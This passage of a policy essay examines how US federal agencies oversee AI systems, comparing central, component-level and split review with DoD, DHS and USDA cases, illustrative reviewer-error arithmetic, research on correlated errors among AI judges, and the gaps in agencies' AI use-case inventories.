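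OMB also kept the inventory, the governance board and waivers at the center. It has the CAIO set up the process for deciding which uses are high-impact and track those decisions for the whole agency. The title of Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* fairly describes this structure, though the fact sheet presents the change as a fundamental shift.

### When there is nobody on the spot

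Both designs assume that someone has time to check the AI. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at USDA, told a conference in Washington on October 21, 2026 that keeping a human in the loop had become "untenable" because the department no longer had the staff or contract support (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He was talking about people who check AI agents' work in real time, and he did not propose dropping review before deployment. He would let agents run alone only with minimal privileges, a strong risk framework and continuous monitoring of the network. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, wanted to keep humans in the loop.

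USDA shrank from 110,384 employees to 90,078 by mid-June 2025 (Clayton, 2025, *USDA's Staffing Cuts Detailed*). In July 2026, the department told a court that it planned to hire nearly 16,000 people that year but expected most of its hiring initiatives to produce no net gain (Farm Policy News, *Farmers Struggling to Get Services from Depleted USDA Workforce*).

Staff losses like these weaken the case for component control more than its supporters admit. Hayek's "man on the spot" is useful because he is there, and when he resigns, his knowledge of the loan office leaves with him. The remaining staff have less time to notice when a tool starts making odd recommendations.

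Central oversight can fail too. When the inspector general asked about eight USDA uses that looked high-impact, the central IT office had not performed or documented the required reviews. The inspector general blamed the department for putting adoption ahead of controls and did not mention staffing as a cause. Rojas proposes replacing human checking with monitoring software, which would be easier to run centrally because one team can watch the whole network. The software could catch an agent opening files it has no reason to open, but it would probably miss one that wrongly recommends denying a farmer's loan, since nothing on the network would look unusual. Dropping human oversight would also put a high-impact use out of compliance unless the CAIO granted a waiver.

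### Marking one's own work

The main objection to component control is that a unit reviewing its own work will approve it. Supporters reply that outsiders can correct this bias through rules, audits and liability, without taking over the decision.

Jensen and Meckling develop this reply with a distinction from the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen, in which some people propose decisions and carry them out while others ratify them and monitor the results. A component could propose and run its AI while someone else ratifies or monitors it. But if an outsider has to ratify each system, the component no longer controls approval. If the outsider only monitors, a bad system will already be running when anyone independent sees it.

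Central rules are easy to apply, but the people who write them lack local knowledge, so the rules block good choices along with bad ones. Jensen and Meckling think flat prohibitions work best for conduct that is almost never right, such as theft. Their view would support a ban on deploying a high-impact tool with no test at all, but not a rule that fixes one acceptable error rate for every checkpoint.

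An audit at USDA corrected a system of self-reporting, as supporters of component control say audits can, but it came late and the department's remedy was central approval. Inspectors worked from July 2025 to March 2026 and published in May, when the systems they examined had been in use since at least the 2024 inventory. They could not verify that the inventory was complete because it relied solely on what the owners of each AI use reported once a year. The department accepted all four recommendations and promised, among other fixes, an AI checklist for every IT purchase, with the CAIO or a delegate approving or denying each submission.

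Liability is the weakest of the three inside the federal government. OMB states that M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by an untested tool has to sue under some other law. If the suit succeeds, the money usually comes from the Treasury's Judgment Fund rather than the component's budget. A company can charge the damages to the division that caused them, which gives its managers a stronger reason to be careful if they expect to still be in their jobs when the case ends.

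## The case for splitting the work, and for independence over location

A department can split AI oversight by having headquarters write the rules, the components apply them, and a separate auditor check both. Others think the argument over which office does what is mostly a distraction. They say a reviewer can be effective at any level as long as she is independent of the program, sees new systems early and has allies outside the agency.

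### Three lines, hubs and spokes

Internal auditors call the split among rules, execution and checking the "three lines" model, and banks use it widely. The first line is the operating unit that uses a system. It is responsible for the risk, so it has to test the system and fix what goes wrong. The second line is a risk office, whose specialists set standards and challenge the operating unit's judgments without running anything themselves. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the first two are doing their jobs, and it reports to the board of directors instead of the managers it audits.

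Splitting oversight means no single office has to be good at everything. In a department that buys face-matching software, for example, the component would test the software on its own checkpoint cameras. The central AI office would decide what a proper test must include, and would ask for an explanation if the component had used passport photographs instead. A year later, the inspector general might pick the software from the inventory and ask for the test records.

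Federal departments don't fit the model perfectly. A risk function should gain nothing from the systems it reviews, but M-25-21 also gives the CAIO the job of promoting AI. An inspector general has a whole department to audit, so most AI systems will never get an audit of their own.

The three lines model specifies who does which task but not where the specialists sit. In a hub-and-spoke design, a central office (the hub) keeps a core of specialists and places others (the spokes) inside the components. An embedded specialist goes to the component's planning meetings, so she can hear about a system before anyone buys it. She can also call the hub when she meets an unfamiliar problem or when a manager pressures her to approve something.

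How well this works depends a great deal on who employs her. She will find it harder to object if the component's head writes her performance review than if the hub does. DHS had this trouble with its civil rights and privacy oversight. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, headquarters had little leverage over the components' own oversight offices, whose reporting lines sidelined headquarters' civil rights and privacy staff.

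### The Defense Department's federated approach

The Defense Department has tried to split AI oversight in this way, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 14, 2026) examines how that has gone. Officials at the department's central AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), told GAO that they take a "federated, collaborative approach" to Responsible AI, the department's term for its way of making AI safe and trustworthy. A 2022 plan assigns the CDAO to write guidance and policy, and the components, such as the military services and defense agencies, to carry them out. The department reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026.

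The plan contains 64 tasks. One of the first that the components finished was to name or hire Responsible AI leads. Since May 2021 the department has also had a Responsible AI Working Council, where the CDAO and the components can work out common problems. On paper, this is a reasonable hub-and-spoke design, in which the leads are in effect the spokes.

In its *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), the DoD Inspector General found that a directive defining the role of the CDAO, the department's hub, was due on June 1, 2022, but was still a draft in June 2024. Officials blamed the delay on the amount of coordination the directive needed across the department and a shortage of policy staff. Both the CDAO and the department's chief information office said the missing policy had caused confusion about the CDAO's responsibilities. The department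 has since issued the directive. A department that splits duties among many offices has to get all of them to agree on the split, which is one reason such documents take a long time.

Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post summarizing GAO's findings, reports that the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said they had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. The Air Force, for example, had difficulty finding out about other components' practices while it was building its own governance structure. The council still has no charter, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

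The CDAO's Responsible AI program had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions as of February 2026, Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. According to Bot Mutiny, the CDAO told GAO that it was unlikely to fill the rest while it restructured, and 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were incomplete in April 2026, almost four years after the department issued it. Three people cannot look closely at 378 use cases. Under the federated plan they do not have to, but they do have to write guidance good enough for the components to follow.

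GAO also surveyed 10 components about one AI use case each, including automatic target recognition and agentic AI. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or taken steps to do so, and seven had done the same for oversight activities. But EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said no requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs. The Marine Corps said Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, so the hub had not given the component what it needed.

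Ten use cases cannot represent 378, and GAO does not generalize from them. The published findings also do not show that these gaps led to an unsafe system going into use. A respondent who is unsure about monitoring may be the wrong person to ask. But a component that runs a target-recognition system should know who monitors its outputs, and it is a bad sign if the person who answers GAO's survey does not.

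### A demotion and a new strategy

On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO, which had reported directly to him, under the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion." Feinberg wanted to speed up the delivery of AI and bring research, engineering and operations closer together. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the CDAO's predecessor, thought the force would take the move to mean that AI "isn't a priority." But Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that bringing the department's innovation offices together had let the CDAO move much more quickly.

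Shanahan and Mapes were arguing about how well the department would adopt AI, which is a separate question from safety. For oversight, the more important change is that the people in charge of Responsible AI now work for an official whose main job is to develop new technology. There is also reason to worry about their influence. The Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the military buy commercial technology, once reported to the same under secretary. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials reportedly found that this limited the unit's influence, and Congress later ordered its director to report directly to the secretary.

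In January 2026, the secretary of defense issued a new AI strategy under the department's secondary name, the "Department of War." GAO says the strategy includes a "wartime footing," new timelines for AI development and metrics for how new AI affects the mission. The secretary also wants models free from usage policies that might restrict lawful military applications. In a three-lines design, the operating units do most of the testing, and the new timelines and metrics give them less reason to spend an extra month on it.

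Officials told GAO that the task of the CDAO's Responsible AI Division was to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, while also removing policy and regulatory barriers. Good tests can speed up adoption, because a commander is more likely to use a tool she trusts. But when a test would delay a deployment, the division has to choose between rigor and speed.

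Supporters of the federated approach could say that the Defense Department never gave it a fair trial, since the hub had three people and the council stopped meeting. I think they would be partly right, because the evidence is about a hub that the department let run down.

Splitting the work may not avoid the problems of a central office. A federated design also suffers when headquarters loses interest, because its components depend on headquarters for guidance, tools and a place to compare notes.

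### Everyone assumes that someone else has checked

The usual objection to splitting the work is that each layer relies on the others. A component might think a tool must be safe because headquarters supplied the testing kit. Headquarters sees the component's signature and assumes that someone ran the tests. The auditor samples a few systems and trusts that the risk function has checked the rest. If each layer does a little less because the others exist, the result can be worse than oversight by one office that knows nobody else will check.

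The Defense Department has conditions in which people could relax because they expect others to check. The CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit is voluntary, according to the DoD Inspector General, so headquarters could have provided it without anyone using it. The central reviews missing at the Agriculture Department may be another example. Neither case proves that people relaxed for this reason, since overwork would look much the same in an audit.

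Supporters reply that the department should write down who signs for each check. GAO made a similar recommendation, asking the CDAO to define the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency, and to address its staff shortage. The department agreed to both. Writing down these responsibilities might take a long time, since the directive came out years late.

The separate auditor is supposed to notice when the other layers fail, and here it did, but slowly. According to Bot Mutiny, GAO's audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026. The council began meeting again partway through, which may be a coincidence. GAO's earlier recommendations have a mixed record. The department set up a yearly review of its AI strategy, which satisfied one recommendation from a 2022 GAO report. It only partly accepted another, on setting a timeline for defining its AI workforce, and said it needed more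 money. As of September 2025, it had given GAO no further information. GAO cannot compel the department to act, so it has now asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations.

### The same chip in two departments

People who put independence ahead of location rely heavily on a comparison from before the current wave of AI. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) compares two departments that wanted to put radio frequency identification (RFID) chips, which a reader can scan without contact, into travel documents. A 2002 law required both to write a privacy impact assessment before buying or building such a system. OMB gave both the same instructions, and neither faced much pressure from Congress or the courts.

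The State Department wanted to put an RFID chip in passports. Its published assessment was about a page and a half long and did not mention RFID or any privacy risk. Staff had discussed "skimming," in which a stranger secretly reads the chip, as early as January 2003. The department did not order tests until February 2005, months after it finished the assessment. It argued that the chip needed no encryption because it held only what was already printed in the passport. Critics pointed out that a thief or kidnapper could use the signal to pick out Americans in a crowd. The department then added encryption, a locking code and shielding in the cover, and the program started a year late.

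DHS wanted to put an RFID chip in the arrival and departure forms of foreign visitors under its US-VISIT program. It published assessments of eight and 33 pages that described the threats to privacy and how the department would address each. The chip would carry only a number linked to a database. The department's privacy officer met with privacy and immigration groups, whose concerns led to changes in later assessments and in the design. DHS dropped the chips in 2007 because the chips could not show that the person leaving the country was the one who had entered. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the assessments and outside attention contributed greatly to that decision.

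Both departments had a senior official at headquarters in charge of privacy, so location does not explain the difference. At State, the job belonged to the assistant secretary for administration, who had many other duties, and the post was vacant for more than a year starting in 2005. At DHS, it belonged to Nuala O'Connor Kelly, a full-time privacy specialist who reported directly to the secretary. Congress had created her position by statute. She believed that neither the secretary nor OMB should edit her office's reports, and she mostly got her way.

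Kelly also put privacy officers inside the operating units, including one for US-VISIT, which gave DHS something close to a hub-and-spoke design. She persuaded the secretary to set up an advisory committee of outside privacy and security experts, which met quarterly, chose its own agenda and questioned officials from across the department. To explain why this helps, Bamberger and Mulligan cite psychological research finding that people think harder about possible objections when they must explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know in advance.

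There are only two cases here, and they differ in other ways. DHS was new and had few settled habits, and part of the account comes from an interview with Kelly herself. Her strong office, with its outside allies, did excellent work on one prominent program, but according to OMB's report for 2006, DHS had no complete and current assessment for 76 percent of the systems that needed one. That was among the worst figures in the government, though State reported that it had assessed 151 percent of its systems, so these numbers are not much good for comparing departments.

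The comparison is better evidence about timing. The State Department tested for skimming after it had chosen RFID, so it could only add protections to that design. Bamberger and Mulligan note that it never seriously asked whether RFID was the right technology. Under M-25-21, too, a component may sign the contract long before the required checks. A reviewer who arrives after that can ask for better settings or more training, but by then it is expensive to switch to a different product.

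Outside pressure can also turn a paper requirement into a real one. The privacy assessments were modeled on the environmental impact statements that Congress had required since 1969. Many agencies resisted the environmental statements at first, but came to take them seriously after a White House council issued detailed guidelines and judges began halting projects that lacked a proper statement. By 2008, nobody had challenged a privacy assessment in court. AI impact assessments are in much the same position, because OMB's AI memorandum gives the public no rights to enforce.

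### Influence without a veto

Margo Schlanger, a law professor, ran DHS's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties in 2010 and 2011. Her *Offices of Goodness* (2014), the main study of offices like it, begins with the difficulty of getting an agency to respect a value that constrains its mission, as when a police force must protect civil rights while it fights crime. Congress can try to spread the value through the agency's whole staff, give another agency a say, or set up an office inside the agency to look after the value. Schlanger calls this kind of office an "Office of Goodness."

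Such offices usually cannot overrule anyone. According to the working-paper version, *Offices of Goodness* (2013), they can instead sit in working groups, give advice, train staff, investigate complaints and report to Congress, and some documents need their clearance before release. They can fail by having no influence, or by coming to think like the agency they are supposed to restrain. Schlanger argues that an office avoids both only with steady outside support, whether from Congress, the White House, the courts, other agencies or advocacy groups.

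An AI reviewer without a veto is in the same position. The DHS office did once win a concession on an AI system. According to ProPublica, the office investigated after reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had run face-recognition searches on millions of Maryland drivers, and the agency agreed to new oversight. The searches had already happened, so the problem was caught after deployment.

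Adrian Vermeule, who co-wrote *Allocating Power Within Agencies*, was struck by how much these offices achieve. Reviewing Schlanger's article in Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, he argued that attention is scarce and officials often neglect a value because nobody in the room thinks of it, so one person whose job is to raise it can make a large difference. Agencies also make concessions in advance when they know the office could alert Congress or the press. But he thought such an office might be helpless against "willful and deliberate abuse."

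Much of what auditors have found in federal AI looks like neglect. FEMA's staff had no reason to write down the fault in their damage model, but they did not hide it. A reviewer who attended the right meetings could have prevented that without the power to block the purchase. But the same reviewer could do little about a department head who knows a system's risks and wants it anyway.

### Closing the office

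On March 21, 2025, the Trump administration told hundreds of DHS oversight employees that it was firing them, as Isacson, Cuéllar Torres and Horan (2026) recount. The cuts covered Schlanger's former office and two ombudsman's offices. A department spokeswoman said that the offices often acted as "internal adversaries that slow down operations." In Schlanger, in *What's Behind DHS's Abuses*,

 the office's former head replies that this was exactly why Congress had created them.

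Congress tried to protect the civil rights office with a 2007 law that requires DHS to give the office's head enough staff and information, and to consult that person before changing policy. Schlanger considers the closure illegal, but the law did not prevent it. She had never claimed that such an office could stop determined leaders. The department has since weakened its central privacy review as well.

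Project 2025, a set of plans that conservative groups wrote for the next Republican administration, proposed having the component named in a civil rights complaint investigate it, with only the inspector general as a further check. That would remove the risk function from the three lines and leave the operating unit and the auditor. Schlanger objects that the inspector general looks almost entirely at criminal misconduct, so nobody would be left to examine a policy that looks lawful but causes violations.

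An office can also lose its independence while it stays open. After Kelly resigned from DHS, her post stayed empty for ten months. Her successor had little background in privacy beyond records law and pushed less hard for the office's authority. A new policy office at headquarters also took over some of the privacy office's influence. The privacy office's formal position had not changed, so much of what Bamberger and Mulligan admired had depended on Kelly and on a secretary who backed her.

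They hoped Congress could make such independence last by having privacy officers report both to the agency head and to Congress. A bill introduced in 2007 would also have let the DHS privacy officer see all of the department's records, and would have required the department to tell Congress if it removed or transferred her. An AI reviewer could have the same protections. Congress would then know about a removal, but it would still have to decide to act.

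Bamberger and Mulligan also concede that the more independent a reviewer is, the harder it is for her to work as part of a program team, because people cooperate less readily with someone who is there to monitor them. A program manager will hesitate to invite a colleague to the first planning meeting if that colleague also writes to Congress. Kelly addressed this by employing both kinds of people, with privacy officers working alongside the programs and a central office and outside committee asking the unwelcome questions.

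## Where the positions part: a worked model of how unsafe systems slip through

Supporters of a central AI office, of control by individual components, and of splitting the work between them can all cite real failures that fit their view, so the cases alone do not show where they disagree. Simple arithmetic helps locate the disagreement, because their claims imply different answers about how often reviewers err, whether two reviewers make the same mistakes, and how many systems a reviewer sees.

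Many later studies start from a model that the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz presented in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In it, people judge projects imperfectly, sometimes rejecting good ones and accepting bad ones. How an organization connects these people partly determines how many of their mistakes become its own. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, any of several people can approve a project alone, so the second person may still approve a project that the first rejected.

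### What a second signature buys

The percentages in this model are illustrative round numbers, not estimates of any agency's performance. Suppose a reviewer passes 30% of unsafe AI systems and 90% of safe ones, and a second reviewer has the same pass rates and judges independently.

| Rule (illustrative figures) | Unsafe systems that pass | Safe systems that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 30% | 90% |
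| Both must approve | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% |
| Either may approve | 1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 51% | 1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 99% |

Component control resembles the first row, and a central veto on top of the component's own review resembles the second. Hardly anyone argues for the third, but a department can drift into it because a vendor that one component turns away can try the next. With five components, the chance that at least one approves an unsafe tool is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, although the tool would then run only in the components that approved it.

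Suppose a department has 1,000 proposed systems, of which 100 are unsafe. A single reviewer lets through 30 unsafe systems and blocks 90 safe ones. With a second mandatory reviewer, only 9 unsafe systems get through, but the department blocks 171 safe ones. The second reviewer therefore stops 21 more unsafe systems and blocks 81 more safe ones, or about four safe systems for each unsafe one. If only 10 of the 1,000 systems are unsafe, the second reviewer blocks about 42 more safe systems for each extra unsafe one stopped.

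So part of the disagreement is about how common unsafe systems are and how much worse it is to deploy one than to lose a safe one. Losing 42 useful transcription tools to stop one bad one would be silly, but losing 42 face-matching tools to prevent a series of wrongful arrests might be reasonable. Both camps could accept requiring a second signature for only the riskiest systems, but someone would first have to sort the risky from the harmless.

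Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees and the cost of reviewing. If any two of three independent reviewers can approve a system, 21.6% of unsafe systems pass (0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7), as do 97.2% of safe ones. This rule beats a single reviewer on both counts, which is a point in favor of the governance boards that OMB requires, but it takes three competent reviews of every system, more than the Defense Department's short-staffed Responsible AI program could supply.

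### Landau's defense of duplication

Budget officials usually treat overlapping offices as waste. The political scientist Martin Landau disagreed in a 1969 article, "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap." Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) reproduces the core of his argument. Landau credited the mathematician John von Neumann with proving that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts if it has enough spare parts. The cost is manageable because it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability." In the model, requiring approval from all three reviewers would let through 2.7% of unsafe systems, and adding a fourth would reduce that to 0.8%.

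Landau also thought that an organization stripped to the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors, according to another post, Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). This is a serious objection to the 2025 policy of cutting layers of approval, because a component that reviews its own tool without a second review may never learn that it was wrong.

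But Landau's calculation covers only the error of approving an unsafe system. Four mandatory reviewers who each independently approve 90% of safe systems would also block about a third of them, since 0.9⁴ is about 66%. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's theory to both kinds of error and applied it to NASA, which can lose a shuttle by launching when it should wait, or waste a launch by waiting when it could have flown. Adding vetoes makes the first error less likely and the second more likely.

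In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) dropped the assumption that agencies act like machine parts and built a game-theoretic model in which they have their own aims. Redundancy can help a political leader whose aims differ from the agencies', but it helps less if even one agency roughly shares her aims. A secretary who has one trustworthy reviewer may therefore gain little from a second. Ting also found that several agencies can do worse than one, because each may leave the effort to the others.

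### When the second reviewer copies the first

The 9% figure depends on the two reviewers making unrelated mistakes. Suppose the second reviewer copies the first half the time and judges independently the other half. An unsafe system that has fooled the first reviewer then fools the second with probability 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.3), or 65%. The share of unsafe systems that pass both reviews is 0.3 × 0.65, or 19.5%. The second review still helps, but it catches only half as many unsafe systems as a fully independent one would.

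Two reviewers who read the same vendor's test report will tend to miss whatever the vendor missed, even if neither deliberately copies the other. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes the same problem in aviation, where engineers multiply small failure probabilities on the assumption that the failures are independent. They had considered it impossible for a DC-10 to lose all three hydraulic systems, but in 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and the debris disabled all three.

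Reviewers who rely on AI models to check work could share errors about as much as the worked model assumes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested AI judges that pick the better of two answers. It measured error correlation, which is 0 when one judge's mistakes reveal nothing about another's and 1 when both are wrong on exactly the same items. Copying half the time produces a correlation of 0.5. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were 91–93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so these three are equivalent to about 1.4.

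*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs drawn from 71 models and found that when both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. Using models from different companies did not help, since their errors were about as correlated as those of models from the same company. More accurate models shared more errors. Models acting as judges also scored models less accurate than themselves too highly, especially those from the same company, which is a reason not to test a vendor's chatbot with that vendor's own model.

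Hossain and colleagues found one remedy. Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones raised the amount of independent information from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8, because the two groups made different mistakes. Majority votes also became slightly more accurate. The tasks were quiz-like and very different from judging whether a benefits system is safe to deploy. Still, the results suggest that a loan officer who knows the applicants may add more to a headquarters review than a second headquarters specialist would, even if she knows less about AI.

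### When each reviewer leans on the other

A second reviewer can also change how hard the first one works. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear plants. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could backfire in three ways: one fault can defeat every layer at once, guards can shirk because others are on duty, and people who feel protected can take bigger risks. A simulation by Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, supported two of the three. Matthew Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that Sagan had shown only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that more guards could still bring a substantial benefit.

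In the model, Sagan's warning applies only if each reviewer becomes nearly twice as careless. One careful reviewer passes about 30% of unsafe systems. Two reviewers who must both approve a system do worse than that only if each passes more than about 55%, since 0.55 × 0.55 is about 0.30.

Experiments have found some slacking, though usually less than that. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports an experiment in which people searched images for rare targets, much as radiologists read mammograms, alone or as the first or second of two inspectors. Second inspectors spent less time searching when they could see the first inspector's marks, but showed no sign of slacking when they could not. Pairs found more targets than people working alone in both versions, but when the marks were hidden they also raised more false alarms.

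A reliable machine may be a worse partner than a person. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot that had marked nearly every defect but missed five. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while students following the robot found 3.3. The students following the robot still moved the cursor over almost the whole board, so a supervisor would have thought they were inspecting it thoroughly. In the model, if the second reviewer becomes twice as likely to pass an unsafe system while the first stays careful, 18% of unsafe systems get through (0.3 × 0.6). If both reviewers slip that far, 36% get through, which is more than the 30% that one careful reviewer would pass alone.

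Voting rules have a similar effect. In one of the ten experiments in Piezunka and Schilke's *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, teams of MBA students played venture capitalists choosing among nine startups. Students voted for an average of 2.86 startups when one yes vote committed the team, and 3.89, or 1.36 times as many, when it took two. Someone who needs a second vote can hope that a colleague will catch her mistake, and she has less reason to wonder why everyone else said no. If a two-signature rule made each reviewer 1.36 times as likely to pass an unsafe AI system, 16.6% would get through instead of 9%. The students were voting on startups in general, though, so the experiment does not show that they became worse at spotting bad ones.

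These results favor having the second reviewer reach a judgment before seeing the first one's verdict. OMB's independent reviewer instead comments on an impact assessment that someone else has already written.

### Systems that headquarters never sees

So far both reviewers have seen every system. Suppose instead that the central office sees only 40% of the unsafe ones and the components decide the rest alone. Of the systems that both review, 9% pass, and of the others, 30% pass. The total is (0.4 × 9%) + (0.6 × 30%), or 21.6%. (The committee of three produced the same figure by coincidence.)

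Better reviewers at headquarters would hardly change this. Even if they caught every unsafe system they saw, 18% of all unsafe systems would still slip through. If the office kept its ordinary reviewers but saw 80% of unsafe systems instead of 40%, that share would fall to 13.2%. A department that can afford one more hire might do better with someone to read purchase orders and network logs than with another tester.

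The 40% is a share of unsafe systems only. If components report harmless tools more readily than risky ones, headquarters could list most of the department's systems and still miss more than half of the dangerous ones. Even the component's own reviewers don't know about some systems, such as a chatbot that arrives in a software update. Nobody reviews these, so all of the unsafe ones pass. If headquarters sees 40% of unsafe systems, only the component sees another 40%, and nobody sees the last 20%, then 35.6% of unsafe systems get through.

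### The weakest step sets the ceiling

To catch an unsafe system, a department has to learn of it, rate it as risky, find the fault, and stop or repair it. Suppose the responsible officials learn of 90% of unsafe systems and rate 80% of those as risky, reviewers find the fault in 70% of those, and the department stops or repairs 60% of those. The department then catches 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 30%, of unsafe systems, even though each step works more often than not. Acquisition Talk gives an example from manufacturing, in which 100 steps that each work 99% of the time all succeed in only 36.6% of attempts.

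The department cannot catch more than 60% of unsafe systems while the last step stays at 60%, however good the other steps get. Perfecting the first step would raise the share caught from 30% to 34%, while perfecting the last would raise it to 50%. Landau's redundancy also helps most at the weakest step. A second independent reviewer at the checking stage would raise the share caught from 30% to 39%, while a second independent official with the power to stop systems would raise it to 42%.

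### Three questions for the evidence

Rating a system and checking it both amount to recognizing the danger, so the four steps reduce to three questions: who finds out that the system exists, who recognizes the danger, and who can stop the system. The positions imply different answers.

| Position | Who finds out | Who recognizes the danger | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central office | Headquarters turns up systems that components failed to report | Components rate similar tools differently and lean toward low ratings, which headquarters corrects | Systems stop when headquarters has a veto; components rarely withdraw their own |
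| Component control | Components know first, and report less when they fear a veto or a long wait | Operating staff notice the faults, which headquarters misses on paper | Components that measure errors withdraw bad tools; headquarters mostly approves what it is sent |
| Splitting the work | Lists are complete where headquarters sets the form and a separate auditor checks it | Components catch faults when they test to a central standard; faults slip through where each layer assumes another has looked | Audit findings lead to withdrawals, if someone has the written duty to act |
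| Independence over location | Lists have gaps wherever the people compiling them would rather avoid review | Ratings follow the reviewer's incentives, at headquarters as much as in a component | Only a protected reviewer with outside allies stops a system that leaders want |

Some findings would fit several rows. If an agency's inventory omits a component's tool, the central camp will say that headquarters should have looked for itself, and the component camp may say that the unit hid the tool because approval took too long. Discovery through a network log at headquarters would favor the central office, while discovery through a complaint from the officers who used the tool would favor the component.

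Ratings are also hard to interpret. The inspector general at Veterans Affairs (VA OIG) found that the department had rated a note-taking tool high-impact but not two general chat tools. Whether that was bad judgment depends on how clinicians used the chat tools, which the ratings don't show.

The third question is the clearest test of whether the decision-maker's location or independence matters more. If a central officer has full power to stop a system, knows that it fails the rules and lets it run because the department's leaders want it, then moving the decision to headquarters has not helped. If central officers regularly refuse in that position, and component heads facing the same facts do not, then advocates of centralization are right about the step where others usually doubt them most.

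## Who finds out that a system exists: evidence from AI inventories

A central AI office can review only the systems it knows about. Federal agencies learn of most of their AI through the yearly use-case inventory, which relies on the staff who run each system to report it. The inventories are the best public evidence on who finds out that a system exists. But nobody has a separate, complete list to compare them with, so auditors can prove that an inventory is missing systems without knowing how many.

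### From data call to public list

OMB starts each yearly inventory by giving agencies a set of questions. An agency's chief AI officer, or a small team working for that officer, passes the questions to the agency's components in what officials call a data call. In each component, whoever is responsible for a use of AI fills in a form about its purpose, stage of development and risks. The central team checks the answers, sends the inventory to OMB, and publishes a version without the entries the agency may withhold. OMB then combines the public versions into one file on GitHub.

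A system can be left out of an inventory for several reasons. Its owner may not know that it contains AI, or may think the rules don't cover it. One form may describe two different uses. The definition of AI can also change. OMB's 2023 instructions covered every regression model, a basic statistical tool, but its 2024 instructions did not.

The IRS publishes its AI inventory through the Treasury Department, and the public version is much shorter than the internal one. According to a March 2026 GAO audit, the IRS had 126 active AI uses on its internal list in June 2025. It considered 65 of them too sensitive to publish, exempt as research, or both. Twenty-five of the remaining 61 appeared as individual entries in Treasury's public inventory the following January. IRS officials said that Treasury had held back some of the others, and that some owners had asked to keep theirs off. The public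 could therefore read about roughly a fifth of the agency's AI uses. The internal list matters more for catching unsafe systems, though, because reviewers inside the agency use it.

Annual reporting can also delay disclosure. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that the administration moved the deadline for publishing 2025 inventories from December 2, 2025 to January 28, 2026 because of a 43-day government shutdown. The Agriculture Department had sent out its data call on September 2. A component there that started using a new tool in October would have had no routine reason to report it until the next call. If that call and the next publication came in the same months, the public would first read about the tool some 15 months after its first use. Agencies can collect reports more often than once a year. The IRS instructs owners to report a use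 as soon as managers approve resources for it, which should remove most of the delay if they comply.

### What the total counts

Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, but only about a third of the entries describe AI in regular use. Agencies had already retired about 9% of the reported uses. In Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), Valerie Wirtschafter found that nearly 60% of the uses with information on their stage were pilots or had not yet reached deployment. Agencies rated 445 uses, or 12.3%, as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of those, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Five agencies (Health and Human Services, NASA, Veterans Affairs, Energy and Justice) account for just over half of the list.

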